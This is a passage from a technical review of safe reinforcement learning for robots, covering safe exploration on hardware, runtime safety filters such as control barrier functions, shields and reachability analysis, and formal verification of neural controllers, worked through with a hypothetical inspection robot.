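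This is strong evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with motor and sensor delays, but weaker evidence about how often it fails. Even if all five runs in a set had no violations, the chance of a violation in the next run could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tyres also stood still in a small arena with a motion-capture system, while the inspection robot would have to learn around moving people using its own sensors.

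### Sampling plausible models

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues, including Wendl and As, proposed a different way to allow for uncertainty. Their method, SBSRL, draws a set of plausible models and requires the policy to meet the budget in every one, as robust training does in simulation.

It also replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that each episode be informative enough. If the policy with the highest reward already visits enough uncertain states, the robot follows that policy. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends.

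Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then close to the best one that safe steps can reach from the starting policies. The proof needs at least one sampled model to be very close to the real robot, and the number of samples grows steeply with the number of state variables:

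$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n_s(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where $B$ limits the error of the starting model and $\phi$ rises as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $\delta$ = 0.01, $B$ = 1 and $\phi$ = 1, a cart-pole with 4 state variables needs about 1,900 models. A robot with 36 needs about $10^{24}$. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models suffice in practice.

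In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with five seeds each, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. On a real race car with three seeds, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and remained safe, while a version that checked only the ensemble's average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The comparison also supports SOOPER's caution, since neither method relies on an average prediction.

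### Updating the policy without exploring on the robot

A team can avoid some of these risks by keeping the trial and error in simulation. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) check a simulator-trained controller statistically before release. Their controllers then coped with severe disturbances on hardware. This approach reduces the need to learn on the robot, but it does not help if the real robot has a fault that the simulator did not include.

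The test that Tangri and Calliess run on a safe controller's recorded data can also be used to approve a series of candidate policies from simulation. Testing repeatedly normally makes an error more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe policy, 20 independent tests of unsafe policies have a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one. Tangri and Calliess's test keeps the total chance of error below a chosen limit, however many updates follow and whenever the team decides to stop.

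This guarantee is just as strong with a poor simulator, but the candidates need more real data to pass. However, because each candidate has to resemble the safe controller, a robot whose safe controller is slow may still need to explore.

### Checking the assumptions in the logs

The safety guarantees for learning on the robot depend on correct uncertainty estimates, a safe fallback and proper resets. Any of these can fail while the robot still appears to be learning well.

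Engineers can check the model's uncertainty estimates by comparing each predicted next state with the measured one. If the model gives 95 per cent ranges, about 25 of the 500 steps in an episode should fall outside them. If 100 do, the model is overconfident. The theorems hold only if their wider ranges contain the truth at every state, including states the robot has not visited, so engineers should count misses separately for new floors and fast manoeuvres. The models in an ensemble can also all make the same error, like the simulators that all assumed a full battery. The log would then show little disagreement among the models, and their errors would mostly be in one direction.

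Engineers need to test the fallback on the robot before learning starts, including in the states where it will have to take over. A fallback that always walks at 0.43 m/s may be safe from a standing start but can still fail if it takes over when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s on wet tiles. During learning, engineers should compare the predicted cost after each takeover with the measured cost. The prediction is pessimistic, so it should be higher than the measured cost on average.

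Resets are easy to overlook because simulators perform them automatically. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both assume that the robot is reset to a known range of states before each episode, and both list learning without resets as an open problem. In a plant, the inspection robot starts each episode wherever the last one ended. If it finishes 90 cm from a worker, it begins the next episode with a full budget but still too close. A person can carry it back to the start, or the fallback can walk it back, but the cost of that walk must count too.

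The invented logs below, each covering 100 episodes with a budget of 1, show how these failures might look.

| Situation | Episodes with a takeover | Steps outside the 95% range | Cost after takeover, predicted and measured | Share of cost in the first second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly, early | 60% | 5% | 0.6 and 0.3 | 10% |
| Working properly, later | 10% | 5% | 0.4 and 0.2 | 10% |
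| Overconfident model | 5% | 20% | 0.3 and 0.9 | 10% |
| Unsafe fallback | 100% | 5% | 1.5 and 1.3 | 10% |
| No proper reset | 70% | 5% | 0.8 and 0.7 | 60% |

A fall in the number of takeovers is therefore a good sign only if the model's predictions remain accurate. An overconfident model fails to predict danger, so the fallback rarely intervenes. The unsafe fallback takes over at the first step of every episode because the model predicts that the fallback will exceed the budget. If the model's training data contain no failures of the fallback, however, this warning will be absent, and the first sign of the problem will be a rise in the measured cost.

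When a check fails, the robot should stop exploring until the engineers have found the cause. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends the same for any robot that cannot justify any trial as safe. The inspection robot's team should also keep people out of the area while it learns, as in the first hardware trials. SOOPER and SBSRL limit the average cost per episode, and a limit on the average is acceptable for bumps against a tyre but not for collisions with a worker.

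## Checking and correcting actions while the robot runs

A trained policy can still output a dangerous action, especially when the floor or a nearby person is unlike any in its training. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action before the robot carries it out. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces the others.

The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts. A monitor tests the proposed action, a fallback policy can keep the robot safe from its current state, and an intervention rule sets what the robot does when the test fails. Engineers can design all three without knowing how the learned policy works, so one filter can serve several policies.

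### Safe sets

The simplest monitor, which checks only whether the robot is too close to anything now, may react too late for the robot to stop in time. Suppose the inspection robot has a hard limit of 0.3 m from any person, in addition to its budget for time spent within a metre. It is walking at 1.5 m/s on dry concrete towards someone standing still 0.5 m away, so it has not yet broken the limit. But if it brakes at 3 m/s², about half the deceleration the floor allows, it needs 0.375 m to stop. It ends up 0.125 m from the person, which breaks the limit.

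A safe set excludes states like this one. Every state in the set satisfies the constraint, and from every state the robot has some way of acting that keeps it in the set from then on. For a robot walking straight towards a stationary person at distance $D$ and speed $v$, the safe set contains the states where

$$h = D - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 3} \ge 0$$

At a distance of 1.0 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the margin $h$ is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.375 = 0.325 m. At 0.5 m and the same speed, it is −0.175 m. If the robot starts inside the set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there, the robot never breaks the limit.

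This margin is calculated for a stationary person and a dry floor. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.8 m before it stops, and the margin becomes −0.475 m. On wet tiles, where the robot needs 1.15 m to stop, the margin is −0.45 m even if the person stands still.

### Shields

A shield enforces rules written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a rule might require the robot to always wait outside a lift until everyone has left it. Software translates the rule into a safety automaton, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines as a finite set of states, some of which are safe, and a table of how each event changes the state. Once the automaton leaves the safe states, it cannot return to them.

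The shield also needs a simplified model of the surroundings. Suppose engineers divide an aisle into cells. At each time step the robot moves zero, one or two cells, and this number can change by at most one from one step to the next. If the robot is moving two cells per step and there are two free cells between it and a box, it can move two more cells without a collision. But it is then right next to the box and can slow only to one cell per step, so it hits the box on the next step.

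A program can find in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable. It marks every collision state, then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state.

In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. According to the paper, the main drawback is that shielding needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. For a walking robot, a grid of states fine enough to represent braking would have a huge number of cells. Shields are therefore better suited to rules about zones, doors and the order of tasks. Later versions can adapt when the dynamics change.

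### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works directly with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe set, and for which the robot always has an action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive gain. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The filter looks for the permitted action $u$ closest to the policy's proposal $u_\pi$:

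$$\min_u \; \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top f(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the rate of change of the state $x$ under action $u$. For many robots the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose first that the policy commands a walking velocity and the robot follows it instantly. The margin is the distance minus the required clearance, so it shrinks at the approach speed. With a margin of 0.4 m and a gain of 2, the filter limits the approach speed to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m/s, so it reduces a command of 1.5 m/s to 0.8 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, after one second the margin has fallen to about 5 cm and the speed limit to about 0.1 m/s.

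For a single constraint, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give an exact solution that needs no solver:

$$u = u_\pi + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a^\top u_\pi)}{\|a\|^2}\,a, \qquad a = \nabla h, \quad b = -\alpha h$$

Like ATACOM, this formula changes only the part of the velocity that reduces the margin, so it does not slow sideways motion.

A real robot cannot follow a velocity command instantly. Going from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s within one 0.02 s decision would take a deceleration of 35 m/s², about six times what dry concrete allows. The filter should therefore use the margin that includes braking and choose an acceleration $u$ instead. The condition becomes

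$$-v\Big(1 + \frac{u}{3}\Big) \ge -\alpha h$$

When the robot is 1.0 m from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s, with a margin of 0.325 m and a gain of 2, it must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more. At zero margin it must brake at the full 3 m/s². The filter never requires more than that while the robot is in the safe set, so a permitted action always exists.

The gain determines how early the filter acts. With a gain of 2, it starts to slow a robot walking at 1.5 m/s when the person is 1.43 m away. With a gain of 10, it starts at 0.83 m and brakes more sharply.

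Finding a valid barrier function is harder than using one, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists. A common method for robots that control acceleration, the high-order barrier function, combines the clearance with its rate of change but ignores limits on the motors. One example is the condition $5(D - 0.3) - v \ge 0$. At 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s, the left side is zero, so the state counts as safe. But to keep satisfying the condition, the robot would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², more than twice its limit. In the tutorial's race-car example, the method also classified as safe many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

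### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set. It asks how well the robot could do from each state if it thought only about safety. Let $l(x)$ be the clearance to spare in state $x$, negative if the robot has broken the limit. The value function is

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \ge 0} \; l(x(\tau))$$

Each way of acting from now on has a smallest clearance along its path, and $V$ is the largest of these clearances. For the robot at 1.0 m and 1.5 m/s that can only brake or accelerate, braking hard is best, and $V$ is 0.325 m, the same as the braking margin. If the robot can also step aside, $V$ may be higher, in which case the filter can safely let the robot come closer.

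With discrete time steps, a computer can find $V$ by applying one rule repeatedly to every state:

$$V(x) = \min\big\{\, l(x),\; \max_u V(f_D(x,u)) \,\big\}$$

where $f_D(x,u)$ is the next state. The usual filter leaves the policy alone until $V$ is about to fall below zero and then switches to the safest action.

The computing resources this calculation needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables, according to the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for a car described by five variables. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, while the full state of a walking robot has dozens.

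Engineers can instead calculate the value function $V$ for a simple model, such as a point with a position and a speed, and rely on the walking controller to make the robot follow the model's motion. They can also train a neural network to approximate $V$ for the full robot, but the approximation lacks the exact function's guarantee unless someone proves that the network's errors are harmless.

### Predictive filters

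A predictive safety filter does not need to calculate the whole safe set in advance. Instead it searches for a plan that brings the robot to a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f_D(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathcal{C}, \quad x_H \in \mathcal{S}_f$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of states that satisfy the constraint, $\mathcal{S}_f$ is the set of known safe end states and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. The robot carries out only the first action, then the filter plans again.

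If the search fails at the next decision, the robot follows the rest of its last plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes this backup, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends it to robots with nonlinear dynamics and to models learned from data. If the model is uncertain, the filter has to check every state the robot might reach, not just the predicted one.

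The inspection robot needs 25 decisions to stop from full speed, so its plans must cover at least that many decisions. A request to keep walking at 1.5 m/s passes as long as the robot could still stop in time after one more decision. The robot can therefore keep this speed until it is 0.71 m from the person, half the distance at which the barrier filter with a gain of 2 intervenes.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used a predictive safety filter to keep a miniature car on its track while a person or a policy trained by imitation drove it aggressively. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that predictive filters usually need more computation on the robot than other safety filters do, but less computation beforehand.

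Some filters check only one fixed backup manoeuvre, which is faster than a search. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters evaluate the policy only through that manoeuvre. If the inspection robot's backup is to brake in a straight line, the filter can block a fast turn around a pallet because braking halfway through would send the robot into the pallet, even though the complete turn is safe.

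| Filter | What engineers supply | Work on the robot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Logical rules and a finite model | Look up permitted actions | Continuous motion needs too many states |
| Control barrier function | A valid function $h$ and a model of the dynamics | Solve a small optimisation problem | Hard to find $h$ when the motors have limits |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | A model of the dynamics | Look up $V$ and switch if needed | About six state variables |
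| Predictive | A model and a set of safe end states | Plan ahead at every decision | Computing time |

For the inspection robot, a barrier function with the braking margin is a sensible first choice for keeping clear of people. It is easy to calculate and inspect, and the walking controller can handle the legs. This filter does not protect the joints and motors, which need their own.

### A barrier filter on an arm and a humanoid

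In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on real hardware. The filter converts the policy's command into motor torques, then solves a quadratic program for joint accelerations that respect limits on joint position, speed and torque and keep parts of the robot from hitting each other. One version stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would produce.

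The policy for a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm had learned to reach targets without any safety training. When the researchers changed the arm's starting posture, the policy without the filter drove a joint past its limit and triggered a shutdown. Both versions of the filter prevented this. In ordinary reaching, where the arm was not at risk of exceeding a limit, the filter had no measurable effect on its path.

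The harder test used a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy had already been trained with Constraints as Terminations. The table shows violations per second over runs of about a minute on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
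| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version cut total violations by 92 per cent, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations, which a simple cap on each motor would also have prevented. Joint-speed violations fell by only a quarter with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, both versions removed every violation. The difference between simulation and the real robot is probably due to modelling errors, as the robot's official model was more than 8 kg too light. The researchers corrected the masses as well as they could and estimated the remaining disturbance while the robot walked.

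The filter took about 0.35 ms per cycle on a laptop-class processor, under 15 per cent of the 2.5 ms available, so this kind of filter is fast enough to run on a humanoid. The tests show that a filter can protect the robot's own joints and motors. They did not include people or obstacles, so they do not show that it can protect a bystander.

### Whether to train with the filter

A team can add the filter after training a policy as usual, or keep it in place during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter blocks every action that leaves the largest safe set and changes no others. The best safe policy never triggers this filter, so the learner can still adopt that policy. Filtered behaviour is always safe, so it cannot outperform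 the best safe policy.

Real filters are rarely perfect. The barrier filter with a gain of 2 slows the robot much earlier than necessary, and a policy trained with it may learn to avoid an aisle it could safely use. The theorem also covers only the end of training, not how quickly the policy learns.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Four-legged robots played a game in which an attacker tries to cross a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The researchers trained one policy with a learned filter and four others without it, then tested those four with and without the same filter. Each entry in the table is based on 31,200 simulated games.

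| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
| Reward penalty | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| CPO | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |

The policy trained and tested with the filter won 78 per cent of its games and was safe in 88 per cent. Adding the filter only after training usually improved safety but lowered the win rate of three of the four policies. In a second version of the game, where both robots attack, adding it after training improved safety for all four and changed win rates by no more than 7.4 percentage points. According to the researchers, the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

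On a real Unitree Go2, the policy trained with the filter played 20 rounds against a person and broke its safety rules in three. The other policies did worse overall, but they ran without the filter on the robot, so these rounds do not separate the effect of training with the filter from the effect of running with it. The three failures also show how far a learned filter can fall short of the perfect one in the theorem, though the person was trying to beat the robot.

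Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend using the filter to correct the policy's actions during training, lowering the reward more for larger corrections, and starting every episode from a state that the filter can keep safe. When training with PPO, the program must store the action that the policy proposed rather than the corrected one, because PPO's update depends on how likely the policy was to choose the stored action. On a small Crazyflie drone, a policy trained this way followed its path more smoothly than one whose actions were filtered only at deployment.

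The evidence favours training the policy with the filter that will run on the robot. This evidence comes from games, simulated navigation and a small drone, and the size of the benefit for an inspection robot is unknown.

### A policy that leans on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may never learn to be safe without it, because the filter hides the consequences of the policy's mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured this in a simulated navigation task across 1,000 test environments. A policy trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of them with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. A policy trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4 per cent.

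Penalising corrections largely solves the problem. In a navigation test by Yang and colleagues, a policy trained with the filter and a penalty succeeded in 99.0 per cent of environments with the filter on and 92.7 per cent with it off. They then ran policies trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter, and the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They argue that noisy sensors make a filter difficult to use on hardware. But the policy in the navigation test failed about seven times as often without the filter, which is a strong reason to keep the filter on a robot that works near people.

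Engineers can detect this dependence by switching the filter off in simulation and by logging how often it corrects an action. If the inspection robot's filter corrects 30 per cent of actions and the rate does not fall during training, the policy depends on the filter.

Frequent corrections can also take a policy into states it has rarely encountered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Braking along the planned path keeps the robot in familiar states but cannot get it around an obstacle on that path. The paper instead proposes training on demonstrations that complete the task by different routes.

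### No permitted action

A hard constraint can be impossible to meet, and the quadratic program then has no solution. For example, if someone steps out 0.6 m in front of the inspection robot while it is moving at full speed, the margin is already −0.075 m. The program also has no solution when two constraints conflict, such as when a person is in front of the robot and a forklift is approaching from behind.

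Engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, because a solver that returns an error does not produce a motor command. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second problem that always has a solution. It allows violations but penalises them, and guides the robot back to states where the original filter works. In the example, the robot would brake fully and stop 22.5 cm from the person. Engineers can also rank the constraints so that, when they conflict, the robot exceeds a torque limit rather than hit someone.

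In Muraccioli and colleagues' simulations on uneven ground, the torque version of their filter found no solution in about 5 per cent of cases, and the acceleration version in 11 per cent. When this happened, they either damped the joints or went back to the policy's own command with capped torques. The choice made no significant difference to how long the robot kept going. The log should count every time the filter finds no solution, because its guarantee does not apply during those periods.

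### Chattering and getting stuck

A filter that switches between the policy and a fallback can produce jerky motion. Near the edge of the safe set, the policy drives the robot forward, the filter brakes until the margin recovers, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times a second. The log shows this as rapidly alternating commands. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure the jerkiness by how much the commands change between steps. A barrier filter makes smaller, smoother corrections than a switch, and training with the filter reduces commands from the policy that would cross the edge.

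Smooth filters can leave the robot stuck. If a tank stands exactly between the inspection robot and its gauge, the policy commands the robot straight ahead, and the closest velocity the filter permits eventually falls to zero. The robot then stays there indefinitely, safe but with the filter active at every step. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that filters can create such resting points, as well as endless loops. Tuning the controller and filter together removed some of them, but only in numerical tests on linear systems. A simpler fix for the inspection robot is to plan a new route after a few seconds without progress.

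### Wrong perception and late corrections

The filter calculates its margin from the robot's own sensors. At full speed, a 10 cm overestimate of the distance and a delay of 0.1 s would together reduce the margin from 0.325 m to 0.075 m. This error would not appear in the robot's log, so testers need external cameras here too. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the required clearance, but extra clearance does not help if the camera fails to detect the person, so the robot also needs a second sensor of a different kind.

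Filters that learn directly from camera images can handle hazards that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that such a filter's value function learns from a cautious safety policy, so its estimates are poor when the policy it has to check reaches different states and takes different actions.

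As with ATACOM, the robot can also cross the limit between decisions. With a gain of 60 and a margin of 2 cm, the velocity filter permits 1.2 m/s, so the robot moves 2.4 cm in the 0.02 seconds before the next check. For a straight approach, the gain times the time step must not exceed 1, which limits the gain to 50 here. Curved boundaries add a further error, which Yang and colleagues prove shrinks as the time step gets shorter. If small violations disappear when the filter runs faster, they probably come from movement between checks. The filter can run more often than the policy. On the H1, the policy acted 40 times a second and the filter ran 400 times a second.

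### When stopping is unsafe

The braking example assumes that the inspection robot is safe once it stands still. But a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall on the person the filter was meant to protect.

The H1 tests show that a robot can respect every limit in its filter and still fall, since the filter did not constrain balance. In 200 simulated trials at high commanded speed, every run with the policy alone ended when the robot broke a joint or collision limit, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the robot broke none of these limits and lasted about 3 seconds, but it fell every time. The tests did not measure the danger of stopping.

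For such a robot, the fallback must end in a posture the robot can hold, and the safe set must include the steps needed to reach that posture. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s needs two more steps, taking 0.8 s, to stop. If it slows evenly, it travels 0.6 m instead of 0.375 m, and the margin at 1.0 m from a stationary person falls from 0.325 m to 0.1 m. Kneeling may be quicker, if the robot can do it without pitching forward.

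The robot can still be moving in its safe end state. The race car in the tutorial by Wang and colleagues has a minimum speed, so its backup slows the car almost to that speed and steers it away from the edge of the track. Similarly, a humanoid could keep stepping on the spot or walk slowly away from the person, if the space behind it is clear.

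## Proving that a policy and its robot stay safe

A safety filter works only if every state in its safe set really is safe. Tests can check thousands of those states, but the set contains infinitely many. Formal verification tries to prove a property for every state in a stated region, and engineers can apply it to a filter, a learned policy, or both together.

### What "verified" can mean

Suppose a tiny network sets the inspection robot's speed as it walks towards a wall. Its input $x$ is the clearance to spare in metres, and its output $u$ is the speed in m/s:

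$$u = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The robot walks at 0.5 m/s while it has at least half a metre to spare, then slows steadily to a stop. An engineer who calls this network verified could mean any of these claims:

| Claim about | Example | What the engineer has to model |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | For every clearance from 0 to 1 m, the speed command is between 0 and 0.5 m/s | The network's weights and the range of inputs |
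| Network and robot for a limited time | From a clearance of 0.4 to 0.5 m, the robot stays within the limit for 10 seconds | Also the robot's response to commands, sensor errors and disturbances |
| Network and robot for all time | From any clearance between 0 and 1 m, the robot never crosses the limit | The same, plus a set of states that the robot never leaves |

A proof about the network alone does not show that the robot is safe. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x + 0.1) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.4)$, where $x$ is the remaining clearance, always commands a speed between 0 and 0.5 m/s. But it still commands 0.1 m/s when no clearance is left, so the robot walks past the limit.

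### Bounding a network's output

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which passes the range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but looser than the true range, 0 to 0.5, because they combine values that never occur together. The lower bound, for example, combines a first term of 0, which occurs only when $x$ is 0, with a second term of 0.5, which occurs only when $x$ is 1.

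Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For inputs from 0 to 0.5, the second term is always 0, so the output bounds are exactly 0 to 0.5. For inputs from 0.5 to 1, they are 0 to 1. This rules out negative speeds but not speeds above 0.5 m/s. Cutting the upper half of the input range into ten slices lowers the highest bound to 0.55 m/s.

Keeping track of how each term depends on $x$ works better. If the input $y$ of a relu lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $m$, two straight lines enclose the output:

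$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(y) \;\le\; \frac{m\,(y - l)}{m - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $y = x - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line is $0.5x$. The speed is therefore at least $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, which is never negative. With $\alpha$ = 1, it is at most $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. These bounds are exact without any splitting. With $\alpha$ = 0 the upper bound would be 1 again, so good verifiers also search for the best $\alpha$.

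Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier combines these ideas:

1. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards inputs that break the property.
2. If it finds none, it bounds the output over the whole region, working back from the output to the input. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.
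3. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into boxes and bounds each one, with tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor. It continues until it has proved every box, found a counterexample or run out of time.

If time runs out, the property may still be true.

*Reluplex* (2017) was an early success. It proved properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The proofs covered the advice the networks gave, but did not show that the aircraft would stay apart.

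### Following the robot step by step

Reachability analysis computes every state the robot could reach from a set of starting states. Assume that the robot follows speed commands instantly. In one decision of 0.02 s, its clearance changes to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.02\,u(x_t)$$

When the robot has less than half a metre to spare, $u = x$ and the clearance shrinks by 2 per cent with each decision. A robot that starts with 40 to 50 cm of clearance has 15 to 18 cm left after a second and never reaches the limit.

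Interval arithmetic gives a much wider range of 3 to 30 cm after a second, even with exact bounds on the network's output. After 55 decisions, the range includes negative clearances, so the analysis can no longer rule out a violation. At every step, the analysis combines the smallest clearance with the highest speed, although the network commands that speed only at the largest clearance. The computed range therefore widens by 2 per cent per decision, while the true range narrows by 2 per cent.

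One remedy is to analyse several decisions as a single large function, which preserves the link between clearance and speed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step version concrete reachability. The symbolic version gives tighter bounds but needs a copy of the network for every decision. For a policy with 512 ReLU units, the inspection robot's ten-second episode would need 500 copies, or 256,000 units in total.

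Exact answers take a lot of computation for the same reason. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact reachable set grows with the number of ReLU units that could be either on or off. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. The paper therefore also gives a method that limits the complexity of the description but produces a larger set. Reachability analysis is best suited to short manoeuvres, such as the inspection robot's stop from full speed, which takes 25 decisions.

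### Certificates for all time

A barrier certificate avoids following the robot through time. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If $g(x)$ is the next state when the policy is in control, $h$ must also satisfy

$$h(g(x)) \ge (1 - \kappa)\,h(x) \quad \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A robot that starts with $h \ge 0$ then keeps $h \ge 0$ at every later decision. A run-time filter changes actions to satisfy a condition of this kind, whereas a certificate proves that the policy satisfies it unaided.

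For the robot approaching the wall, the clearance itself can serve as $h$. With $\kappa$ = 0.02, the condition is $x - 0.02u(x) \ge 0.98x$, which simplifies to $u(x) \le x$. The network outputs the smaller of $x$ and 0.5, so the condition holds for every clearance from 0 to 1 m. The clearance also never increases, so the robot stays in the range that the proof covers. Checking one decision therefore proves safety for all time, which 55 steps of interval arithmetic could not do for one starting range.

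The Lyapunov functions used earlier to keep a learning robot stable can also serve as certificates. To prove that the robot returns to a resting state $x^*$, such a function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x)$$

A barrier certificate could show that a legged robot keeps its distance from people, and a Lyapunov function could show that it regains its balance after a push, but neither result implies the other.

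The conditions usually hold only in part of the state space, such as the states with $V(x) < \rho$. That region can have a complicated shape, but the verifier works on boxes, so Li and colleagues check every state in a box surrounding the region. Each state must either have $V(x) \ge \rho$, which puts it outside the claim, or lead to a next state that has a sufficiently lower $V$ and is still in the box. Without the last requirement, the robot could leave the box in one step and reach a state that hasn't been checked.

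### Learning a certificate and looking for counterexamples

For most robots nobody can write down a suitable $h$ or $V$, so engineers train a network to represent it, often together with the policy. Training alternates with a search for failures:

1. Sample states at random and train the candidate to reduce violations of its conditions.
2. Search for states that still violate them, usually by gradient.
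3. Add those states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, run the verifier. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

The search would return a clearance of zero for the faulty network that still commands 0.1 m/s at the limit. Retraining would then lower that speed.

Some researchers stop before step 4. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes several learned barrier certificates that nobody verified. In those cases, "certificate" means only that the network was trained to be one, so a safety assessor should ask for the verifier's result.

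Older verifiers mostly use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for a state that violates the property. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) that these solvers limit both the size of the network and the number of state variables. The team verified larger networks by extending bound propagation to the network's gradient, which the barrier condition needs in continuous time. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), bound propagation took 4 seconds to verify a controller for an oscillator with two state variables, while the SMT solver dReal took 11 hours.

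Engineers can also train the candidate to improve the verifier's bounds, not just to remove counterexamples. Li and colleagues report that this made a simulated quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify.

A verifier can prove only the conditions it is given. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), one of the first papers to learn a controller and a Lyapunov function together, used an SMT solver to search for counterexamples. According to *Two-Stage Learning*, the 2019 paper mishandled the requirement that the controller hold the system still at the resting state. The system therefore would not stay at the supposed resting state, and the guarantee that it would return there was unsound.

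### Certificates with a stated probability

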